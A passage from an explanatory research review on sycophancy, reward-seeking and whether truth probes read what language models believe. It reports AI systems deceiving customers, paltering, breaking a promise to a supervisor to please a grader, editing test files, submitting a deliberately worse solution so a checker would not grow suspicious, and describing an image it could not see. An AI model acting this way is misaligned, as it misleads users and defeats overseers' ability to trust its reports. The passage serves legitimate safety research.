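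Early research on whether models please their audience studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave models a short biography of a user and then asked for an opinion. Larger models more often gave the answer that matched the user's likely views. Models with and without RLHF did so to a similar degree, which again suggests that models are copying a pattern in written text, where people who talk to each other often share views.

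Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five commercial assistants and looked for its source in the ratings used to train such models. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. Such ratings reward agreement, although they may only strengthen a habit from pretraining.

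In most of these tests, the user's view is in the prompt, so the model only has to match it, whereas a human simulator has to work out what a rater believes without being told. The two studies also measured only what the models wrote, so they cannot show whether a model that agreed with a mistaken user represented the truth internally.

### An assistant that stops following the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the question by controlling what the model knew. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In the experiment, an AI assistant helps a customer in a virtual shop. The assistant has a table of each product's features, while the customer can see only the prices.

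The shop has 1,200 scenarios, each with three products. Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product in each and prepared three versions of the table. In one the product has the feature the customer wants, in another it lacks it, and in the third the table leaves the feature blank. They then compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Another language model sorted each reply by what it claimed about the feature. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

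| The assistant's table | Claims "present", before | "Unknown", before | "Absent", before | Claims "present", after | "Unknown", after | "Absent", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 97.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.8% | 84.5% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 26.3% | 61.9% | 67.9% | 6.3% | 25.8% |

After training, the assistant told customers that a product had the feature in about two thirds of the cases where its own table showed the product lacked it.

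Liang and colleagues summarised each half of the table with Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories go together. If the assistant's claims had nothing to do with its table, all three rows would show the same percentages. After training, these would be the column averages, 83.4% "present", 5.7% "unknown" and 10.9% "absent". The chi-squared statistic, χ², measures how far the real counts depart from that pattern. For each of the nine cells, one squares the difference between the real count and the expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. Then

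V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

where n is the number of replies and k is the number of categories, here three. With one reply for each of the 3,600 scenarios, χ² is about 2,388 before training and 522 after it, so

V before = √(2,388 / 7,200) ≈ 0.576

V after = √(522 / 7,200) ≈ 0.269

Liang and colleagues report a fall of 0.306, from 0.575 to 0.269, with a 95% interval from 0.278 to 0.334. These figures differ slightly from the table's because of rounding in the table.

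A V of 1 means that the table completely determines the claim, and a V of 0 means that the two are unrelated. V does not measure accuracy, since an assistant that always swapped "present" and "absent" would also have a V of 1. V is lower here because the assistant now claims "present" in most of its replies.

To check whether the assistant had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues also asked it the question in multiple-choice form and took the probability it gave the answer as its belief. These beliefs stayed more accurate than its claims. After training, the assistant claimed much more often that a feature was present, and the increase was especially large when its belief in the feature was low.

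They measured this with their Bullshit Index, which is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the model's belief and its claim. Suppose the model gives four products probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of having a feature. If it claims the feature for only the first two, r is about 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims the feature for only the first and last, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it claims the feature for only the last two, r is about −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, because a consistent liar's claims still depend on its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

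The experiment measured multiple-choice answers, which are outputs, so it gives no evidence about the model's activations. It shows that one way of asking produces answers closer to the truth than another does, as in the experiments where researchers asked a dishonest model to judge its own statement.

### Habit or a model of the customer?

Copying cannot explain the change, because the model had the same pretraining before and after, but indifference and rater-modelling both can. A model that had learned to always sound positive would say the feature was there whatever its table showed. A model that represented the customer's position would infer that the customer wants the feature and cannot check for it, and would say the same thing. Telling the two explanations apart would require varying what the customer can see.

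The trained assistant is also some way from either extreme. It said the feature was absent in 25.8% of the cases where it was absent and 1.2% of the cases where it was present, so the facts still had some influence. Part of the fall in V might come from a shift in the model's threshold for saying "present". V counts only final claims, so such a shift would lower it even if the model's scores still ranked the products correctly, much as Qwen3-0.6B's did on the logic problems.

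Some of the wording is harder to explain as habit. After RLHF, paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop. Paltering means misleading people with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. It also became more harmful to customers. In Liang and colleagues' linear model of how good the customer's purchase turned out to be, the penalty for a reply that contained paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the penalty for unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 before and 0.53 after).

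Paltering means choosing true statements that leave a false impression, which seems to require some regard for what is true. But this is weak evidence. An AI judge did the labelling. It agreed with the majority of human annotators 70–90% of the time, but the annotators hardly agreed with one another. The increases were also much smaller, at 8–10%, on a broader set of scenarios.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

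*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports the test in the last row of the table of predictions. The researchers changed what models believe about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

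They could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may take such a prompt for a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 decided that the conflict between grader and user was a test, and wrote the code the user would want. The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, in these steps:

1. They described an invented world in which two authorities disagree. For example, OpenAI's grader rewards code that builds lists with a compact one-line expression called a comprehension, while users prefer explicit for-loops.
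2. A language model expanded each authority's side into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, memos and news articles, with about 10 million tokens in total.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on both sets of documents.
4. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, so that the grader wants for-loops and users want comprehensions.
5. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

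The documents describe what each authority rewards and never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

An earlier version, which changed the model's belief about only one authority at a time, did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and started writing comprehensions. In the same way, a model trying to help users might infer that users like whatever the grader likes. Putting the two authorities in direct conflict rules out that explanation.

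The result is a gap between the two copies. If R is the share of replies that have some feature,

gap = logit R(grader wants it, the other does not) − logit R(the other wants it, grader does not)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues use odds because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale a rise from 50% to 60% counts about the same as one from 90% to 93%.

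To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. For instance, the version trained to please the grader changed its use of comprehensions by 81 percentage points when the grader and the user swapped preferences. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, which had to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

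They then applied the method to four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. These came from a part of OpenAI's o3 training run that trained for capabilities, without safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, using three neutral choices of coding style. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between the other authorities barely changed, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about promises, but results were mixed on the other two sets that the researchers had also used to check the method.

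### Breaking a promise for the grader

Coding style has no right answer, so these results do not concern honesty. To test honesty, Højmark and colleagues wrote one set of documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and a second set with the roles reversed. They tested the models on a coding job in which a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the model cannot finish the job without breaking that promise.

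| o3 checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap in log-odds is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. An indifferent model that had learned to finish tasks by any means, or one that copied human promise-breakers, would break its promise about as often whatever the grader seemed to want. The late checkpoint's behavior instead depended heavily on what it inferred the grader wanted.

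In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an example, the late checkpoint recalls from its fine-tuning that leadership treats lying as a failure. But it reasons that scores usually depend on whether the tests pass, and decides to promise not to use the tool and then use it anyway. It describes this in its written reasoning as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," so it represented the promise as false when it made it.

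The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was trained on the extra documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, but the documents saying it rewards honesty had a large effect. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest in general, on top of the effect of the grader's preference.

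The same pattern appeared on a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The two copies of the early checkpoint differed little, but those of the late one differed a lot.

### Models that learned to cheat

If training on flawed scores makes models attend to the grader, a model that has learned to cheat on its tests should be unusually sensitive to the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to edit the test files.

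Højmark and colleagues ran their method on these models and on the originals. On short Python problems, they averaged the change in the use of comprehensions over the three comparisons that involve the grader:

| Model | Original | Trained to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents do not mention editing test files, so a narrow trick would not explain the change. Redwood had independently reported that its training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi, which matches the larger increase. The documents also described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may mean little to a Kimi model. The figures concern only a choice between two ways of writing a list, so they show that the models will follow the grader's coding preferences, but not whether they would lie to please the grader.

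### How far the evidence from o3 reaches

These experiments support the claim that training on scores can make a model change its behaviour depending on who rates it. It is less clear how far they carry over to a chatbot that answers questions. The checkpoints had no safety training, which developers normally add before release, so the 87% figure does not apply to the o3 that people used. All the evidence of a trend comes from one training run, and the tasks are short and constructed. The promise task closely resembles the situations in the documents, which may make it easier for the model to apply what it has read.

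The method is also delicate. Højmark and colleagues revised their recipe many times before it gave reliable results. If a new model showed no effect, they would not know whether it was indifferent to its grader or the fine-tuning had failed. They also assume that the documents change only the intended beliefs, which they did not test broadly on unrelated prompts. A more capable model might notice that someone had implanted the belief. But a fixed flaw in the documents would affect the early and late checkpoints alike, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them.

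The promise experiment also did not measure quite what the pessimist fears. The grader in the documents rewards something other than what leadership wants, but it is not mistaken about any fact. The experiment therefore shows a model adapting to what a rater rewards, as a human simulator must, but not to a rater's false beliefs. The researchers also measured only behaviour, not what the models' activations represented when the models made the promise.

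### Reasoning about raters that stays in the activations

On tasks that Højmark and colleagues designed to elicit reasoning about graders, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

Højmark and colleagues cite three system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with its models, as more direct evidence. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is the closest case in this literature to a human simulator, because the model chose its answer based on what a checker would conclude. But it is a single incident, and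 the model wrote its reason down.

Anthropic uses a natural language autoencoder, which turns a vector of activations into a short description in words, to look for reasoning that models do not write down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 applies it to tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning. The researchers decoded the activations at fifty random tokens in each episode, and a Claude model judged whether any of the descriptions concerned a grader. In about 5% of episodes, at least one description did, although neither the prompt nor the model's own writing had mentioned grading. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those where the prompt did mention grading, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and does not trust the exact rates.

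A model can think about a grader without tailoring its answers to it, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, tests whether representations of the grader affect behaviour. Anthropic sorted coding tasks used in training by how easily a model could exploit the AI grader. Awareness of the grader that the model left out of its written reasoning was more common on the easily exploited tasks and rose during training. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

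The researchers then computed the difference between the model's activations for "The Assistant is writing code:" and for longer versions that mention grading or exploiting a judge. They used this difference to push the model's activations away from awareness of the grader while it worked. The model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions, all of which the graders seemed to reward. Its reward also fell.

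This is causal evidence that a representation of the grader shapes what a model writes. The effects were mostly on presentation, though, and the solutions changed little. Awareness of the grader was low in real use within Anthropic. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became rarer although this awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts also drives them. The analysis used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

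The evidence on honesty itself is less clear. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.8's representation of being under evaluation, the model deceived more and left out more important information. Its reasoning often identified a problem that its final answer omitted. That would fit a model whose honesty depends partly on whether it thinks it is being evaluated. But the intervention also lowered the quality of the model's output, and pushing its activations in unrelated directions had similar but smaller effects.

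In one case from the Mythos 5 card, the model gave a false answer without any sign of a rater. A user asked about an image that the system had replaced with a placeholder. The model described the image in detail, while fabrication came up repeatedly in its decoded activations. If the decoding is right, the model represented its description as made up and gave it anyway, which looks more like indifference than an attempt to match what the user believed.

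The decoding may be wrong. Anthropic warns that these systems can hallucinate, and that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with certain concepts. For the coding tasks, simple linear probes agreed with the descriptions, but another standard tool for finding concepts in activations detected no grader awareness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, adds that the evaluators mostly come from the same family of models as Opus 4.8, so they may agree because they share the same assumptions.

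### Decoding what someone else believes

The pessimistic argument holds only if a model represents a rater's belief separately from its own. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for such separate representations using short stories in which a character may be mistaken. They trained linear probes that could predict whether a statement was true in the story and, separately, whether the character believed it. Changing the activations along the probes' directions also changed how well the model answered questions about what characters believed, so the model was apparently using those directions.

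The Alice prompts of Farquhar and colleagues and the Bob models of Mallen and colleagues provide similar evidence. But neither required the model to infer what someone believes, because Alice's opinion was written in the prompt and Bob's mistakes followed a single rule that the model had learned in training.

A character in a story also differs from a rater because the story provides everything needed to work out what the character believes, and the model isn't rewarded for agreeing with him. The decoded activations in Anthropic's cards do concern raters, but mostly what raters check and reward, and rarely what they get wrong. Nobody in these studies decoded a rater's mistaken belief alongside the model's own view and showed that the rater's belief determined the answer.

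## Do truth probes read what the model knows, or something that resembles it?

Researchers who want to decode a model's own view alongside a rater's need a probe that tracks the model's view. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes a truth probe this way, as a tool that can detect whether a model believes a statement.

But such a probe is itself a reporter, with the same weakness as the one in the SmartVault, because people can fit it only on questions they can answer. Truth is one of several properties that could match every label. Suppose a rater judges these four statements:

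| Statement | True | The rater accepts it | Sounds plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is in Spain | yes | yes | yes |
| Cows lay eggs | no | no | no |
| Spicy food causes ulcers | no | yes | yes |
| Venus takes longer to spin once than to orbit the Sun | yes | no | no |

A probe fitted only on the statements about Madrid and cows could follow any of the three columns and still score perfectly. If the rater also labels the other two statements, a probe that follows the truth scores lower than one that follows the rater.

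Even with careful labelling, a probe may track something that only resembles truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a probe's training set needs settled, unambiguous claims. On such claims, many properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners. Questions on which these properties differ from truth, such as whether humans have free will, are hard to label.

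Some coincidences between truth and other features of a dataset are easy to miss. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe whose training set included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences, its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they also trained it on other negated sentences. Adding negations is simple, but they expect other coincidences to be harder to remove.

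A linear probe is more limited than the SmartVault reporters, which favours the optimist. It only takes a weighted sum of activations, so it cannot work out what a rater would think, and can follow the rater's opinion only if the model has already computed something close to it. Models do seem to compute such things. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people of a past era believed points almost at right angles to a truth probe. The paper also warns that its truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

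### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

Dylan Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* uses a game designed to separate truth from one property that a probe might detect instead. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the flag's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one letter, using a code that changes on every trial (for example, L for 0 and K for 1).

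Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with a reward of +1 for a true answer to an ally and −1 for a false one. With a rival, a false answer earned +1.5 and a true one −2. In Jayabahu's evaluation, the trained model lied to rivals on every trial and almost always told allies the truth.

Jayabahu then fitted a truth probe on ally trials only, using the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. On rival trials, the final-layer probe almost always scored a bit of 0 above a bit of 1, with an AUROC of 0.006 averaged over three training runs. A researcher might conclude that training had taught the model to hide the truth or stop representing it.

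But the ally trials cannot show what the probe measures. On each of them, the secret bit equals the answer the model is supposed to give. The table shows the scores of two imaginary probes, one that follows the bit and one that follows the prescribed answer:

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Probe that follows the bit | Probe that follows the prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
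| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A probe that tracks truth and one that tracks the prescribed answer give identical scores on ally trials and opposite rankings on rival trials. Fitting a probe to either label on ally trials produces the same weights, because the labels are the same. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement on the fitting data "perfect aliasing".

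It follows that the two AUROCs on rival trials must add up to one. On those trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the bit, so a probe that ranks a pair of trials correctly by one label ranks it wrongly by the other, and a tie counts half for each. Therefore

AUROC (prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC (truth)

For example, suppose a probe scores two rival trials with a bit of 1 at 0.8 and 0.3, and two with a bit of 0 at 0.5 and 0.2. The trial with a bit of 1 scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75 against the truth and 0.25 against the prescribed answer. Likewise, Jayabahu's AUROC of 0.006 against the truth is 0.994 against the prescribed answer. The two AUROCs sum to 1 whatever the model does, so this relationship is not evidence about the model.

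To separate the two labels, Jayabahu fitted another probe on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label. This mixed probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same rival trials from the fourth layer to the last, so the model's activations still encoded the bit.

Inverting the ally-only probe would give a nearly perfect score on rival trials, but it would then get ally trials wrong. The mixed probe could not work by combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's identity either. The bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, so no weighted sum of answer and speaker gives the right result in all four rows of the table. The mixed probe must therefore use something else in the activations, most simply the bit itself.

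The ally-only probe was also accurate in earlier layers. Its score on rival trials collapsed only in later layers, closer to the output. Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern with Bob's mistakes, so they read from earlier layers.

Even with perfect aliasing, a probe does not always follow the prescribed answer. Two other models, an 8-billion-weight version of Llama and Mistral-7B, learned in training to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Ally-only probes on these models still mostly ranked rival trials correctly, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The fitting data allow either outcome, so only testing where the labels differ can show which has occurred.

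### A probe refitted for every prompt

Researchers often compare conditions by fitting a new probe for each one. If the score drops, either the model's representation has changed or the new probe has learned a different property, and the drop alone does not show which.

Jayabahu gave one unmodified Llama 3.1 8B model 15 wordings of the instruction to lie to rivals. A probe refitted for each wording had AUROCs on rival trials that ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under one wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14, so the low scores probably came from refitting the probe rather than from the model hiding the truth.

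The gap was largest under the strictest instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. A probe can therefore pass the usual test on held-out data and still measure the wrong thing. Differences in how often the model lied do not explain the spread, since it lied 80% of the time under two wordings that gave refitted scores of 0.998 and 0.080.

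Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it. When Jayabahu applied a mixed probe fitted on the secret-bit game to a version in which the model has to infer the bit, its score fell to 0.282, while a probe refitted on that version reached 1.000. Reporting both scores is a sensible check.

### What the game cannot show

The most important limit is that the bit appears in the prompt, so the mixed probe may read a copy that the model has carried forward. In that case, the result shows that the model has kept information from the prompt, but gives little evidence about what the model believes.

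Jayabahu addressed this with prompts that never state the bit. For example, one prompt says that queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The model must compare the queues to work out that the bit is 0. When Gemma was instructed to lie, the mixed probe did no better than guessing up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in deeper layers, so it was reading something the model had computed. In a repeat run, the ally-only probe fell to 0.374, a much weaker reversal, and the model lied on only about half of the rival trials. Three attempts to train a model to lie about an inferred bit failed, so nobody has yet shown the stronger reversal when the model must work out the truth itself.

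The comparison between the two probes is also not quite fair, because the mixed probe had about 700 examples and the ally-only probe about 350, and Jayabahu did not rerun them with equal numbers. A mixed probe also requires rival trials with truth labels, which someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying would not have.

Finally, the model may not use the information the mixed probe detects. When Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the trained Gemma model's activations, at most 2 of 1,000 false answers became true. In a model that was only instructed to lie, adding the ally-only direction changed the answers much more than adding the mixed one, even though the mixed probe identified the truth more accurately.

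### Detecting lies or detecting instructions

Lie detectors have a similar ambiguity. Researchers often build one by instructing a model to be honest in some prompts and to deceive in others, then fitting a probe to tell the two apart. The labels record which instruction the model received, which researchers hope indicates whether it lied.

Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two agree, provided that each instruction covers half of the trials, that the deceptive instruction calls for a lie on those trials, and that answers are either true or false:

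agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

Llama lied on 11.8% of trials when instructed to be honest and 68.8% when instructed to deceive, so its behavior matched the instruction 78.5% of the time, averaged over the two instructions. Gemma obeyed fully, lying on 0% and 100% of trials, so its behavior always matched. Trials with a fully obedient model can't show whether a probe detects lies or instructions, because the two always coincide.

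Some researchers write the model's reply for it, so that the text is the same under both instructions. Jayabahu tried this with replies that gave no value for the bit and so could not be lies. The probe still distinguished the instructions, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.95 on new wordings and episodes. A high score in this set-up shows that the activations reflect the instruction, but not whether the probe would detect a lie.

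### The model's verdict on its own answer

Jayabahu chose what the model should say. In ordinary question answering, the property most likely to be confused with truth is whether the model judges its own answer correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether a correctness probe tracks the answer's actual correctness or the model's judgement of it.

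Lu had four models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, answer maths problems and questions about film actors, eight times each. Where a model had given at least one right and one wrong answer to a question, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept the pair only if the model was at least 70% confident in both verdicts. The probe used activations from the end of each answer, before the model was asked about it, so the probe could not simply read the verdict.

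Lu fitted the probe by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones, without using the model's verdicts. The test used right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses, so truth and verdict disagree in both cases. A probe for correctness should score the right answers higher.

In all eight transfers, from maths to films or from films to maths in each model, the probe tended to score the wrong answers higher. A wrong but endorsed answer outscored a right but rejected one with a probability between 0.567 and 0.874, equivalent to an AUROC for correctness between 0.126 and 0.433 on these cases.

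A small example shows how correct labels can produce this. Suppose an answer's correctness moves the activations one unit up or down along one axis, and the model's verdict moves them three units along another. If right answers usually get a favourable verdict and wrong ones an unfavourable verdict, the difference between the averages lies close to (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6). The score is then 2 times the first number plus 6 times the second:

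| Answer | Model's verdict | Activations | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | (1, 3) | 20 |
| right | wrong | (1, −3) | −16 |
| wrong | right | (−1, 3) | 16 |
| wrong | wrong | (−1, −3) | −20 |

The probe clearly separates the answers the language model judges correctly, scoring the right one 20 and the wrong one −20, but it ranks the other two the wrong way round. In Lu's simplified model, if correctness shifts the activations by a and the language model's verdict shifts them by b, the wrong but endorsed answer outscores the right but rejected one by 4b² − 4a², which here is 36 − 4 = 32. The probe follows whichever property has the larger effect on the activations.

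Lu also used the verdicts to split the probe into two directions, one for the verdict and one for correctness. The verdict direction carried over between maths and films in all eight cases, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction did worse than chance at ranking the conflicting answers in all eight, with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441. It may still contain part of the verdict signal, which would explain this. The results were similar on a general knowledge test and a two-answer version of TruthfulQA, and they held up when Lu removed the effects of the answer's length and the probability the model assigned to it.

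A probe that follows the model's verdict will still predict correctness well on a typical test set, because models usually judge their answers correctly. Lu kept only questions with both right and wrong answers and confident verdicts, so the study does not measure how often verdict and correctness conflict. In the one exception, on held-out maths questions, Llama 3.1's correctness direction did rank the conflicting answers by correctness, slightly better than its verdict direction ranked them by verdict. Lu tested only probes built from differences between averages, so another kind of probe, or one fitted on the task itself, might find correctness where these did not.

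The result matters less to the optimist than it first appears, because a direct translator should report what the model represents as true, including its mistakes. A probe that endorses the model's sincere errors is therefore closer to a direct translator than one that corrects them. But the verdict in Lu's study is a one-word answer to a follow-up question, so it is also an output. Lu notes that it may reflect how familiar or fluent the original answer is, or the model's commitment to that answer, as well as any real check. A probe that only predicts this verdict adds little to asking the model for it.

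On misconceptions, Cho and colleagues' probe far outperformed the models' own verdicts, which does not fit a probe that only follows the verdict. But they fitted it on TruthfulQA itself, where the wording reveals part of the answer, while Lu's directions came from maths and films.

### The answer the model finds likelier

A correctness probe might also measure how likely the model is to give an answer. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer's basin as all the texts a model might write that give that answer, and its mass as their total probability. If 60% of a model's solutions to a maths problem would end with 12 and 30% with 14, whatever the steps, the masses are 0.6 and 0.3. Yu, Li and colleagues propose that directions found with correctness labels mostly reflect these masses.

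For most of their tests, Yu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and estimated the masses from the model's scores for the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options. They fitted correctness probes separately on questions where the model strongly preferred the correct answer and on questions where it strongly preferred a wrong one, using correct labels for both. They compared the probes with a baseline that picks the answer whose words have the highest average probability under the model. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the probes fitted where the model was right beat the baseline, while those fitted where it was wrong did worse than the baseline on the same held-out questions.

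They also fitted a probe only on pairs of wrong answers, training it to pick the one with more mass. On a set of science exam questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct answer 78.0% of the time. The baseline scored 50.0%, and a probe fitted on pairs with a large difference in mass, whether or not they included the correct answer, scored 79.4%.

If a model's preference among answers is a reasonable measure of what it believes, as an optimist could argue, then these probes do read beliefs. But those beliefs already show in the output, so a probe of this kind would not recover what the model leaves out of its answers.

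Answer probability cannot explain every result. Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked "Volvo Buses" above five other answers, although the model had almost no chance of writing it. Lu's pattern also remained after controlling for answer probability. Yu and colleagues worked mostly with fixed lists of answers, and estimating the masses is harder when a model writes freely.

Their work also complicates the evidence that models use the truth. They subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones, and added the resulting direction to the activations of Gemma-3-4B. This favoured whichever answer the model already gave a higher probability, whether it was right or wrong. A direction that makes a model more accurate overall might therefore work by strengthening the model's existing preferences, most of which are right. This could explain part of the improvement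 that Li and colleagues and Cho and colleagues saw when they shifted activations along their truth directions.

### Standards for calling a representation a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation should meet to count as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that what a probe decodes should be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts by assuming the speaker is right about whether it is raining but assumes nothing about their views on monetary policy.

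Coherence means the decoded beliefs should be consistent with each other. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work on sentences joined by "and".

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and people. Without it, we couldn't use a probe fitted on settled questions to judge disputed ones. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity, because the direction that separates true from false statements about cities differs between positive and negated sentences. They think better methods of reading activations might find more uniform representations.

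Use requires the model to rely on the representation when deciding what to write. To test this, one could shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that belief. Use is hard to test because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs, but they write different things.

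The probes in this literature meet the standards unevenly:

| Probe | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, on misconceptions | 0.80–0.94 | 0.926 on paraphrases; negation not tested | 0.39–0.66 on other kinds of question | adding the direction cuts wrong answers from 56% to 52% |
| Jayabahu, ally-only, strictest prompt | all correct on held-out ally trials | not tested | 0.080 on rival trials | not tested |
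| Jayabahu, mixed, on trained Gemma | 1.000 on rival trials | not tested | 0.282 on inferred bits | at most 2 of 1,000 answers change |
| Lu, correctness direction | 0.219–0.483 on conflicting answers in seven of eight cases | not tested | 0.167–0.441 on another subject | not tested |

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. It tested the activations of a range of models against all four standards. Large models met the accuracy standard well, and shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Probes fitted on varied data found consistent directions across subjects, which suggests that some failures of uniformity come from fitting probes on narrow data. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal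 functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

But even a probe that meets all four standards could be tracking what well-informed people think. Their views are mostly right on settled questions, roughly consistent, and cover every subject, and a model can use them to predict human text. Herrmann and Levinstein note that "believed by most Westerners" would pass a test of coherence. The standards are good at ruling out accidental features such as sentence length, but they do little to distinguish a direct translator from a simulator of a knowledgeable rater.

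Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods for finding beliefs inside a model are too fragile, and that researchers should ground claims about a model's beliefs in behaviour. But behaviour can also mislead, since a model that has learned to please its raters would behave as if it shared their beliefs.

### What to check before believing that "the model knew"

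When a paper reports that a model knew the truth but stated a falsehood, a reader should ask which other properties the probe could be following, and whether anyone tested it where those properties disagree with the truth:

| What the probe might follow | Cases that separate it from the truth |
|---|---|
| The answer the task calls for | prompts that call for a false answer |
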